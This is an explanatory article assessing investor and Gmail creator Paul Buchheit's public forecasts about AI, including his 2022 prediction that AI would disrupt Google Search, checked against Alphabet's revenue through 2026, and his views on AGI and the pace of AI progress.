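# Paul Buchheit on the speed of AI progress and the prospect of AGI

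## Who is Paul Buchheit, and where are their views on AI recorded?

Paul Buchheit (born 1977) is an American software engineer and investor who created Gmail, Google's email service, and later became a partner at Y Combinator (YC), a US firm that funds and advises very young startups in exchange for shares. Buchheit often posts on X, as @paultoo, about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving, which businesses it will disrupt, and whether it will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Buchheit's background is in building products and picking startups, not AI research, and Buchheit has a financial stake in the answers to these questions.

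### From Google to Y Combinator

Buchheit grew up outside Rochester, New York, studied computer engineering at Case Western Reserve University and worked at Intel for about a year before sending a résumé to six to ten small companies that used Linux. Only Google made an offer, in 1999. The company had perhaps seven or eight engineers then, Buchheit recalled on The Social Radars, a podcast that YC co-founder Jessica Livingston hosts with Carolynn Levy. Case Western Reserve says Buchheit was Google's 23rd employee.

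Gmail opened to the public in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage, when rivals gave a few megabytes. Mike Solana puts the difference at 250 to 500 times in *The Tech Insurgent's Battle for the Future*, an interview with Buchheit for the online publication Pirate Wires. While working on Gmail, Buchheit also wrote the first prototype of AdSense, Google's program for running advertisements on other people's websites, according to *Paul Buchheit*, a chapter in Livingston's book of interviews, *Founders at Work*. The AdSense work is relevant to his posts on AI because in December 2022 he predicted that AI would disrupt Google Search, which depends on advertising.

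After Google, Buchheit founded FriendFeed with three other former Google employees, including Bret Taylor. The site gathered people's activity from many social networks into one stream. It grew fastest on days when Twitter was down, and then it stopped growing. On The Social Radars, Buchheit said the team never had the right product and that FriendFeed was too similar to two much larger competitors. One of them, Facebook, bought FriendFeed in 2009. Buchheit stayed at Facebook for about a year and moved to YC in 2010. The introduction to 20VC's podcast interview *Y Combinator's Paul Buchheit on Creating Gmail Version 1.0 & Leadership Lessons* (2017) gives the year of that move.

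Buchheit's time at YC was interrupted. When he appeared on The Social Radars, as Elon Musk was remaking Twitter, Livingston spoke of their work together in the past tense and urged him to come back. By August 2024 he was a group partner again. In June 2025 YC's president, Garry Tan (2025), announced in *Dalton Caldwell's Move to Partner Emeritus* that Caldwell, a managing partner, was leaving day-to-day work to start an investment firm called Standard Capital with Bryan Berg and "our very own Paul Buchheit".

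Tan gave Caldwell's new title but not Buchheit's, and descriptions have differed since. Morrison Foerster (2025), the law firm that advised the new fund, calls both founders former YC partners. A research brief by F4 Fund lists Buchheit as "YC Partner Emeritus", while Standard Capital still used "YC Partner" in early 2026. The strongest evidence is Y Combinator's *YC General Partners*, which in June 2026 listed sixteen people, not including Buchheit. Buchheit most likely keeps some tie to YC but no longer helps run it, and now works mainly at Standard Capital.

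### What Buchheit stands to gain

Standard Capital invests at the "Series A" stage, the first large round after a startup's seed money, and only in companies whose product already has real customers. Its first fund is $425 million (according to Morrison Foerster), and it plans to back about twenty companies a year and own at least 10% of each. In a September 2025 video transcribed in the newsletter *Letter #297* (KG, 2025), Buchheit said the aim was a community of "the top up and coming AI founders", drawn from the best 2% of companies coming out of YC, though startups that never went through YC may also apply. The firm wants businesses that could be worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion. A 10% stake in a $100 billion company would be worth $10 billion, more than twenty times the whole first fund, though the stake would shrink as the company issued new stock.

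Buchheit also has older investments. He had invested in more than 200 startups by 2017, according to the title of Kuria (2017), *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*. Buchheit told The Social Radars that the food-delivery company DoorDash had probably paid best so far, and that the payments company Stripe might do so once its shares traded publicly. Neither began as an AI company, but software startups of every kind now build on AI models, so faster progress in AI affects much of what an investor like Buchheit owns, for better or worse.

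Of Buchheit's ties, the one to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bears most directly on forecasts about AGI, and it is hard to measure. In December 2015, Y Combinator's *OpenAI* (2015) presented the organization as the first group affiliated with YC Research, the firm's research arm. Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's full-time chief executive, was then president of YC. Y Combinator announced that when Altman moved up to oversee several YC programs and YC Research, Buchheit took over as managing partner of the core startup program. So Buchheit worked closely with Altman in these years.

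It is less clear whether Buchheit also put in money, and how much. Standard Capital calls Buchheit an "original investor in OpenAI" and F4 Fund says "early investor", but neither gives a sum or a date. The wording is puzzling because OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which takes donations and sells no shares. The donors it named at its launch included Altman, Musk, Livingston, Peter Thiel and YC Research, but not Buchheit. OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investment in the usual sense only in 2019. "Original investor" may refer to an investment in that arm, to an early gift, or loosely to YC's part in the founding.

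YC owns a piece of OpenAI. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) reported in May, citing an unnamed source, that the stake is about 0.6%, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber complained that the press quotes Paul Graham, a YC co-founder, on Altman's character without disclosing the stake. He does not mention Buchheit, who as a former YC managing partner may have a large share of its holdings, a trivial one, or none. Still, it seems right to disclose YC's stake when quoting Buchheit on where AI is going.

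Buchheit may well have expected AI to advance fast before he invested in AI companies, since anyone who sincerely believed this would want to own parts of them. The investments therefore don't show that his posts are salesmanship. But investing does change the consequences of being wrong. Buchheit told The Social Radars that startup returns come from the outliers, and that an investor who misses a single one can fail. Someone who thinks this way can sensibly back ten bold ideas and expect most of them to flop. Forecasters who want to be well calibrated (so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) can't work like that. Buchheit may bring the investor's habit to his posts, in which case their confident tone is a weaker guide to the odds than a reader would assume.

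### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed definition, and whether a forecast comes true can depend on which one is used. Torenberg, Smith and Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*, sort the definitions into economic, cognitive and "godlike" ones. Roughly, economic definitions are based on how much paid work AI can do, cognitive ones on whether it matches the range of human thinking, and godlike ones on whether it far exceeds anything people can do. An AI system could meet one of these definitions years before another. In August 2026 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, argued in a conversation with Theo Jaffee that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee (2026), in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Someone using a godlike definition would find that absurd. The definition at the top of this section, AI that does most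 intellectual tasks at least as well as people, is closest to the cognitive kind.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. Engineers who use an AI model to write code for its successor have completed one turn of this loop, but progress speeds up only if each generation of models shortens the work on the next. If the first generation took twelve months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit inside two years. If the savings dwindle instead, because the remaining problems get harder or because experiments still need scarce computer chips, the loop speeds up progress only modestly. People who post about self-improvement do not always say which case they mean.

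An open model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The company behind a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and sells access, so it can monitor, limit or cut off customers' use. Buchheit and the hosts of the podcast Lightcone, like many people, call open models "open source", although many developers release the parameters but not the training data and code. Buchheit sees the distinction between open and closed models mainly as a question of who ends up with power over AI.

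### The posts and the interviews

Most of the record consists of short posts on X, and interviews supply some of the reasoning that the posts leave out. Solana's interview is undated, but Buchheit says in it that Boeing's Starliner spacecraft launched "yesterday", which places the conversation in early June 2024. Solana wrote it up as an essay, with long passages of argument between the quotations, and the two agree so closely that it is easy to mistake Solana's views for Buchheit's. For instance, it is Solana who suggests that AI may be "the last human invention". In that part of the essay, Buchheit compares AI with fire and asks whether it will centralize power or spread it.

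The other main interview is Lightcone's *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom* (2024), a 49-minute episode of YC's own podcast from 9 August 2024. It was the show's first episode with a guest. The hosts asked whether Buchheit believed that AGI would definitely arrive, and whether OpenAI in 2016 was comparable to Google in 1999. They were his colleagues at the time, so the conversation is relaxed and they don't press him hard. Ochtarcus' transcript labels the speakers only by number, so anyone quoting from it has to work out which one is Buchheit.

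### What a short post can establish

The great advantage of a post over an interview for testing a forecast is its date. For example, Buchheit told Solana about being a Microsoft intern in 1995 and hearing Bill Gates explain that the open internet was fine for technical people but that normal people wanted something more curated. Buchheit recalled thinking that Gates was obviously wrong. The story may be accurate, but nobody can now check what Buchheit expected in 1995. Buchheit told it almost thirty years later, when the outcome was known, and people tend to remember the occasions when they were right.

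The December 2022 thread is different because its date shows that Buchheit made a public prediction about Google before the outcome was known. Buchheit wrote that the company "may be only a year or two away from total disruption".

The prediction is vague, though. "May" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance, and strictly speaking no outcome can refute it. "Total disruption" could mean that Google's advertising income collapses, that people stop using its search engine, or merely that the product changes beyond recognition, so a critic and an admirer could each pick the meaning that suits them. Later interviews clarify a little what Buchheit meant, but reasons given in 2024 may partly reflect events since 2022. One post is also not enough to judge a track record, which would require all of Buchheit's predictions, including those nobody quoted and any Buchheit has deleted.

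The deadline is the strongest part because it can be checked. The two-year period that began with the thread ended in December 2024, and Google reports its advertising income every quarter.

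## What did Buchheit predict about AI and Google Search, and what happened?

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone on X posted "Google is done" and invited readers to compare the quality of the chatbot's responses. Buchheit shared the post the next day and wrote that Google might have only a year or two before "total disruption" (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, 2023). He gave his reasons in a short thread.

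### The thread

Buchheit expected AI to eliminate the search results page, where Google makes most of its money. So even if Google caught up in AI, it couldn't fully deploy the technology "without destroying the most valuable part of their business".

Buchheit claimed in the thread that catching up to a better chatbot would also hurt Google, because someone who already has a good answer has little reason to click on the ads around the links. Google therefore couldn't solve the problem just by spending enough to catch up.

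In a passage quoted in Fortune's *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023), Buchheit also described what would replace the search results page. The browser's address bar would become an AI that completes the user's thought as they type and offers the best answer, which might be just a link to a website or product. The AI would use the old search engine in the background to fetch pages, then summarize them. Buchheit compared this to having a professional researcher who finishes instantly. He expected AI to do to web search what Google had done to the Yellow Pages, the printed business directory. The directory had been "a great business", he wrote in a passage quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gmail Creator Predicts AI Will Totally Disrupt Google Search*, until Google became so good that people stopped using the Yellow Pages.

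Two details don't fit the argument well. First, if the best answer can be a link to a product, a company can pay for its link to be that answer, so advertising may outlive the results page. Second, the Yellow Pages lost to a newcomer from outside the directory business, whereas Google already owned the search engine that Buchheit's imagined AI would rely on, and also owned Chrome, a browser with such a bar.

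### How the press reported it

IFLScience covered the thread about a week after ChatGPT's release, under a headline that AI "could" put Google in serious trouble. Most of the coverage came two months later and was less careful. According to the headline of Hearing's article, bots like ChatGPT would destroy search engines within two years. Business Insider's *Gmail creator warns Google is 'only a year or two away'* (2023) left "may be" out of its headline, though the article quoted the post in full. It also dated the post to "Wednesday", which made a remark from the day after ChatGPT's launch look like a new one from February. According to the article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Google's business would last two years at most. BGR wrote that ChatGPT would put Google out of business. Neowin was one of the few outlets to keep "could".

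Buchheit wrote "AI", not "ChatGPT". Hearing and Business Insider both report him as saying that the disruptor might not be ChatGPT, though neither quotes his words. The confusion is understandable, since the post he was sharing was about ChatGPT. Hearing added that Google's model would fail unless companies like it adapted. This misses the point of the thread, because Buchheit thought adapting would itself do the damage.

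Still, reporters who presented Buchheit as certain about the outcome were right to do so. His "may be" applied only to the date. He said without qualification that AI will eliminate the results page and that Google can't fully deploy AI without destroying its best business. But they were wrong to present him as certain about the timing and to treat disruption as the death of the company.

### What the experts replied

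TechNewsWorld asked six analysts and executives about the forecast. Noam Dorros of the research firm Gartner agreed that people would rather read one short summary than dig through several results. Rowan Curran of Forrester, also a research firm, pointed out that many searches have no single answer; someone looking for a restaurant, for example, may want a list with ratings. Curran also thought that constantly retraining a language model on fresh web data would cost too much. Buchheit's design avoids that cost because the AI looks up pages when someone asks a question, so it doesn't need retraining to cover yesterday's news.

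Ross Rubin of Reticle Research objected that a rival could build something better and still struggle to reach people, because Google was the default search engine in Chrome, on Android phones and, through a deal with Apple, on iPhones. Buchheit's design doesn't solve this problem, since if the browser bar became an AI, Google was in the best position to choose which one.

Greg Sterling of the analysis site Near Media argued that AI answers might not disrupt much if every search company, including Google, offered them. He said it "would be unwise to bet against them" but warned that AI content could reduce ad clicks. Even Ben Kobren, who worked for the AI search company Neeva and had an incentive to emphasize Google's troubles, would not predict how much would change in two years. Liz Miller of Constellation Research expected AI to disrupt practically every industry within two to five years,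 in which case Google would be one of many companies affected.

### The two years

The period Buchheit named ran from December 2023 to December 2024. In the third quarter of 2024, Google's search revenue reached $49.4 billion, or 56% of the total revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024). Alphabet reported search revenue of $54.0 billion for the fourth quarter.

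Business Insider says that about 80% of Google's $257.64 billion of revenue in 2021 came from advertising, or roughly $206 billion. The advertising lines for 2024 in *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), a breakdown of the company's accounts, add up to $264.6 billion. Google's advertising revenue was therefore about 28% higher in 2024, the year the forecast ran out, than in 2021, the year before Buchheit made it. PPC Land reported that in July 2026 Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, counted twelve quarters in a row of double-digit growth in company revenue, a run that began in the summer of 2023.

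Google Search began to change in May 2024, when Google started showing American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries at the top of the results. This fell far short of total disruption, but it was the first large step towards what Buchheit had described.

### The results page

The results page still exists, and Google puts more AI on it every year. Besides AI Overviews, Google now has AI Mode, a conversational search that it opened to all US users in May 2025. By October 2026, AI Mode had about 1 billion monthly users and AI Overviews about 2.5 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, described the two as "one seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

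Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, notes that Google offers no setting to turn AI answers off, and that the main workaround is a filter that shows only web links. Google has also moved AI Mode towards the place Buchheit had in mind. In June 2025, it began testing an AI Mode button inside the search bar on its homepage.

But Google has not replaced the page. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default way to search, but two days later denied meaning that it would replace the main search engine. In late October 2026 one user reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from a Chrome session, which led to speculation that Google was pulling back. As Rijo points out, nobody else had confirmed the report, and in the same week Google brought AI Mode ads to ten more countries.

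Buchheit was right that an AI would read the search results and summarize them for the user, and that hundreds of millions of people would want this. He was wrong that it would "eliminate" the results page. For most queries, the summary appears above the old page, which keeps its links and many of its ads. In early 2023, BGR correctly doubted that results pages would soon be obsolete, because people like to compare several film reviews or scroll through products.

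### Did Google catch up?

At the end of 2022 it was reasonable to wonder whether Google would be among the leaders in AI. It had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and even Sterling, who rated its technology highly, called the company slow to release it. Buchheit gave his own explanation for that slowness on the podcast Lightcone in 2024. By the autumn of 2026 Google was clearly among the leaders. In late October its model Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though only people working in cyber defense could use the model then. It followed a series of delays, according to Newsroom America. The Gemini app, Google's direct competitor to ChatGPT, had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

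None of this counts against Buchheit, who wrote "even if they catch up", but his argument now depends entirely on the claim that AI answers would destroy Google's search revenue.

### Search revenue

Search revenue rose 13%, from $198.1 billion in 2024 to $224.6 billion in 2025. The table continues the series by quarter, with the early 2026 figure calculated from the growth rate.

| Quarter | A year earlier | Search revenue | Growth |
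|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $54.0 billion | $63.1 billion | 17% |
| January–March 2026 | $50.7 billion | about $60.3 billion | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | $54.2 billion | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| July–September 2026 | $56.6 billion | $63.4 billion | 12% |

The four quarters total about $250 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Alphabet counts some other Google properties under the same heading, so the results page alone earns somewhat less, but these figures show no sign of destruction. Search slipped to just under half of Alphabet's revenue in the latest quarter because Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services, doubled its sales in a year.

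The latest quarter is also the best evidence for Buchheit so far. Analysts had expected growth of 15%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, which cut its market value by about $482 billion. On the earnings call, an analyst asked why search revenue was slowing when people were searching more than ever. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, who oversees ad sales, gave several reasons, including that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. This is close to what Buchheit had predicted.

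Growth fell by five percentage points from one quarter to the next. Analysts at Bank of America, whom Lichtenberg cites, estimate that the fall was three points excluding currency movements, and they attribute two of those points to a comparison with an unusually strong quarter a year earlier. That leaves about one point for everything else, including AI. But the estimate covers only the change since the previous quarter, and AI answers could have been holding growth down unnoticed before then.

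Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that clicks on ads rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks had risen 11% and the price had also risen 4%, so growth in clicks slowed while growth in price did not. Meanwhile, the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. We would expect this pattern if people read the AI's answer and stop there.

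Schindler's defense was that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that Google didn't disclose how much less AI Mode earns. Suppose an ordinary search earns 1, an AI Mode query earns *r*, and a share *s* of AI Mode queries are new. A hundred AI Mode queries then earn 100*r* and displace 100(1 − *s*) ordinary searches, so Google gains if *r* + *s* is greater than 1. If more than half the queries are new, as Schindler says, AI Mode loses Google money only if it earns less than half as much per query, or if the searches it displaces are lucrative ones, such as those for insurance or hotels.

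Google is trying to raise *r*. Schindler said on the call that the company was showing ads in AI answers to more users and for more queries, and introducing them worldwide for the first time. Experts disagree about whether this will be enough. In Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise somebody else would. Tom Davenport of Babson College thought the dip was temporary, since Google has usually worked out how to make money from new features. Investors seem to agree more with Shah. Bank of America estimates that Google's core search business is now valued at about 10 times its yearly earnings, compared with 18.7 times for the large American companies in the S&P 500. Investors usually pay that little for profits they expect to stagnate or shrink.

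### Who lost the clicks

Other websites have suffered more obviously. The Pew Research Center found in July 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in about 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when none did. Some of that gap may exist because summaries tend to appear for questions that can be answered in a sentence or two. But the forum site Reddit reported in October 2026 that its traffic from search had fallen meaningfully, and warned that its daily users could drop by more than 10% in the next quarter. Its shares fell 15%. Reddit now plans to push visitors harder to log in.

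Google Network, the part of Google's advertising business that places ads on other companies' websites and apps, has shrunk. Its revenue fell from $30.4 billion in 2024 to $29.7 billion in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it showed 14% fewer ads than a year before. AdSense, the Google Network program whose first prototype Buchheit wrote, is declining. Lost search traffic probably contributed, since pages with fewer visits show fewer ads, but Alphabet's figures don't isolate the cause.

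### The verdict

A defender of the forecast can say that Buchheit described the product correctly one day after ChatGPT came out, including the search engine working in the background, and that he saw why it would be awkward for Google when much of the commentary was about whether Google's AI was any good. On this view, he was early and was wrong about who would be hurt first. Publishers were hurt first, and the harm to Google may be starting now. The defender can also point out that Google has never *fully* deployed AI in search. It keeps the old page as the default, perhaps for the reason Buchheit gave.

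That last point is fair, but it makes the forecast very hard to disprove. A fall in search revenue would confirm it, while growth could be explained by Google not having fully deployed AI yet. Someone who took the thread at face value in December 2022 would have expected the results page, and with it Google's main source of income, to be gone or nearly gone by the end of 2024. Two years after that deadline, the page is still there and earns more than it ever has. Buchheit got the date wrong, and his central economic claim has been wrong so far. That claim will deserve another look if Google makes AI Mode the default and search revenue then shrinks.

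Sterling's reply has proved more accurate than the thread. He expected Google to add AI answers like everyone else, saw that ad clicks might fall, and advised against betting that Google would lose.

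## How fast does Buchheit think AI is advancing, and do they expect AGI?

Buchheit gave Google a deadline in 2022, but he has been much less specific about AGI. He gave his fullest public answer in the Lightcone episode of August 2024, where he said AI was on the path to AGI and would keep improving. He didn't give a date, probability or definition for AGI. AI has changed a great deal since then, and he may have posted newer views on X, so the episode may not reflect his current views.

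### "On the path"

Buchheit seems to have been confident that AGI was coming but unsure what would follow. On Lightcone, a host asked whether he believed that we would definitely get to AGI. He replied "Yeah", and then, "I think we're on the path". The second remark is weaker, since being on the path doesn't guarantee getting there. Just before, the hosts had wondered whether startups, money or humans would still exist after AGI, and Buchheit had said that we don't know.

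The host then asked why smart people disagreed, citing Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, who argued that existing methods would not lead to AGI. Buchheit said he couldn't explain LeCun's view. He agreed that some pieces of AGI were missing, but expected developers to keep adding them one at a time, with AI getting "incrementally better". This doesn't really answer LeCun, because Buchheit assumed that language models were the right foundation, and adding parts to them won't help if they aren't.

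Buchheit appears to be the speaker who compared ChatGPT to a person talking in a stream of consciousness, and who said an obvious next step was to let the AI plan and weigh options before answering. The following month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. He deserves little credit for foresight, since researchers were already working on this, as he said. But o1 fits his view that AI progresses as missing parts are added.

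Buchheit also said he would bet that the basic learning algorithms would be "way better" in ten years, or by 2034, but he didn't say how to measure that. The closest he came to giving a date for AGI was when he said he expected AI to be able to stand in for many people who work over video calls by 2033. He first made that forecast on Bookface, YC's private network for founders. An AI that could do most such jobs would come close to AGI as defined earlier, but Buchheit called the forecast a thought experiment and didn't connect it to AGI.

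### The chain reaction

Buchheit wrote his first neural network in about 1995. It recognized letters drawn with text characters and had roughly a hundred weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. He said that models had trillions of weights by 2024.

Buchheit describes the field as moving in bursts with long stalls between them. The first burst came with the perceptron, a single artificial neuron, and ended when researchers showed that it can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and fires if the total is above a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive or, it must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than *t*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. But then the two weights add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron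 wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

Networks of several neurons solved this problem. As Buchheit remembers it, the field then went quiet again until the early 2010s, when deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of neurons, took off. Programs that taught themselves to win at video games persuaded people at YC that AI had moved from "the indefinite future" to "the more definite future".

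Buchheit argued that AI shouldn't stall a third time because it was no longer a research project that absorbs money and gives little back. He compared the change to putting together two lumps of plutonium, which are merely warm when apart but explode when combined. A nuclear chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split, and dies out if the average is below one. In Buchheit's version, investment makes AI better, better AI solves more problems, and that success attracts more investment. He said the internet passed the equivalent threshold in the mid-1990s. As a sign that AI had passed it too, he pointed out that the country was now discussing how to generate enough electricity to train models.

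The weak point in Buchheit's argument is his claim that people were getting more out of AI than they put in. He can't have meant profits at the leading AI companies, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. His evidence was the number of startups building on AI, but that only shows what founders believed, and a YC partner mostly meets founders who are enthusiastic about AI, not companies that tried it and gave up. His comparison with the internet also partly undermines his argument. The internet kept growing after 2000, but investment in internet companies collapsed that year, and anyone who had counted on investment growing every year was badly wrong.

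Even if the loop works as Buchheit described, AI may not improve faster and faster. If every tenfold increase in spending makes models better by the same amount, spending has to grow exponentially to keep progress steady, and progress slows once nobody can pay for the next increase. Buchheit saw part of this problem. In the same episode, he worried that AGI might need a "trillion dollar cluster" of computers, and hoped that new hardware and better algorithms would bring the cost down.

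This loop is also different from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does some of the research, so progress could speed up without any extra money. Buchheit's loop depends on investors and would work even if people did all the research. In the 2024 episode, he argued only for the investment loop.

### Why he trusts language models

Spending more money can lead to AGI only if the method works, and here Buchheit relied on an idea he traced to his early days at Google, that with enough data a machine can learn what nobody could write down as rules. He built the first version of Google's "Did you mean" feature around an ordinary spelling program, which suggested "turbot axe" for "TurboTax". He then handed the project to a new engineer, Noam Shazeer, whose version, ready within a couple of weeks, learned from web pages and past searches and could even correct misspellings of "Buchheit". Shazeer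 later co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Buchheit was impatient with people who dismiss this as mere prediction. "If you can predict the next word, you can predict anything", he said, because you can write whatever you want to know as a prompt and the answer is what comes next. Mathematically, the probability of a text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. A perfect next-word predictor would therefore give the correct probability of every possible text, including every possible answer to a question.

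He went further and said that a model which predicts this well must "necessarily" have built some model of reality. That is hard to deny for a perfect predictor, since someone who always knew the next move in a written record of a chess game would have to be keeping track of the board. But real models are imperfect, and an imperfect predictor can do well using shallow regularities, such as which moves are common in openings. Predicting what people would write is also different from knowing what is true, since people write plenty of false things. Buchheit conceded that a model trained only on text has a limited view of the world. But he thought human intelligence also came down to recognizing and producing patterns, so he saw no barrier in principle between these systems and AGI.

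### OpenAI as a long shot

Asked whether OpenAI in 2016 was like Google when he joined it in 1999, Buchheit said it was "more of a crazy long shot". He mentioned an email in which Elon Musk had put its chance of success at 0%. (Musk wrote that in 2018, about OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google unless it changed dramatically.)

Buchheit was well placed to judge AI progress, although he played down his part in OpenAI's beginnings. When a host said Buchheit had interviewed many of the early researchers, he replied that he had interviewed only one, Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. By his account, in about 2015 Musk was warning that AI would kill everyone, and Sam Altman asked colleagues whether they should push for regulation. Buchheit thought regulation would make things worse and argued that they should build AI themselves so that they could influence its direction.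 They also feared that Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, would keep the technology to itself. OpenAI's promise to publish its work helped it attract researchers who didn't want that.

At that stage nobody knew when AI might earn money. For years OpenAI worked on things like video games, and Buchheit said that language models made the difference. He remembered how excited Altman was to show him GPT-2, an early language model from 2019.

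This history should lower our confidence in anyone's predictions about the path to AGI, including Buchheit's. He was close to the company that later made ChatGPT, thought it would probably fail, and doesn't claim to have foreseen the method that made it succeed. By 2024 he believed the remaining pieces would arrive one by one. He may be right, but the last big advance surprised even the people looking for it.

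### Why Google moved slowly

The hosts asked why Google wasn't the dominant AI company, since it had the data, the computers and the researchers. Buchheit stressed that he had left in 2006 and was speaking as an outsider. He thought Google had become mainly interested in protecting its search monopoly around the time it reorganized as Alphabet, when its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, stepped back. He saw AI as a threat to that monopoly because it might break Google's business model, as he had argued in his 2022 thread. But "even more than that", he said, it might anger regulators, since any chatbot will sooner or later say something offensive.

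Buchheit gave examples of how nervous Google had become. The company made Shazeer's team rename a chatbot, later known as LaMDA, because it originally had a human name. Researchers couldn't use the company's image generator to make pictures of people, even internally.

Buchheit told Solana in *Paul Buchheit, Gmail's Architect*, the transcript of their June 2024 interview, that incentives made Google cautious. Inside an old and profitable company, people get ahead by managing larger teams and adding steps that others must go through. When he worked at Google, every new product had to pass a launch checklist, and one team got its product added to the list, so nobody could launch anything without first making a widget for that team's product. After Gmail's chaotic launch, Google added more checks to prevent another like it. Over the years, such a company promotes cautious people and loses the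 rest. Buchheit didn't think the caution was foolish, because regulators and the press would have treated a blunder by Google far more harshly than one by a little-known startup.

Buchheit told both interviewers that Google would never have launched AI if ChatGPT hadn't forced it to. "Never" is too strong, because Google had begun letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. But access was tightly restricted, which rather supports his point about Google's caution.

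The change in Buchheit's emphasis since 2022, from lost advertising to fear of being the first to be blamed, matters more. If lost advertising was the main obstacle, it would remain however good Google's AI became. The fear of blame went away once OpenAI had, in Buchheit's phrase, taken "a lot of those bullets". He told Solana that this was why Google could survive an AI answer advising people to eat rocks. So his 2024 explanation, unlike the 2022 thread, gives a reason to expect Google to recover quickly after ChatGPT, as it did. Windows Central's *Gmail creator says Google missed its opportunity with AI* repeated his account of the company's slowness, but "missed" no longer fits, since Google is now among the leaders in AI.

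### Is AI speeding up its own development?

By late 2026, the debate about pace had shifted to how much AI was contributing to AI research, a question Buchheit hadn't raised on Lightcone. The two best-placed sources give different answers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. Models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

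Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's own index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one recent model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, so the company's view is unclear.

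Both reports are consistent with Buchheit's 2024 claim, which was only that AI would keep getting better as people invested in it. DeepMind's explanation for its best model is very close to his. METR's finding, if correct, suggests a stronger process than the one he described.

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much, because code is only part of the work. Suppose a new model takes 100 days to produce, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the model takes 55 days. Even if the coding took no time, the model would still take 50 days, so progress can at most double unless the experiments also get faster.

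In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert bases a broader objection on this kind of friction. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and are getting much better at each narrow task involved, but he expects losses in every cycle of self-improvement. He argues that as a company puts more agents and computing power into a problem, a larger share of the effort goes into repetition. Lambert also draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the closer science gets to understanding intelligence, the harder each further step becomes.

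METR's estimate doesn't refute this. We would expect a single doubling of speed from useful but lossy help, and also from the start of a runaway loop. Lambert is wrong if better models double the speed again, and then again in less time. If the speed instead settles at twice the old rate, AI research will have had a large one-time gain.

Anthropic, which stands to profit from faster AI and also warns about it, defines recursive self-improvement more strictly than usual. In *When AI builds itself*, the term means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that getting there is "not inevitable", but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. AI that doubled a laboratory's rate of progress but still needed human help would not meet this definition.

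## What does Buchheit expect AI to do to work, startups and society?

In early 2025, at a retreat for about 300 founders of AI companies in Sonoma, California, Buchheit asked Sam Altman whether any of their startups would still exist in ten years. If AGI arrived, it might do all the work these companies were doing. Buchheit said afterwards that nobody was sure.

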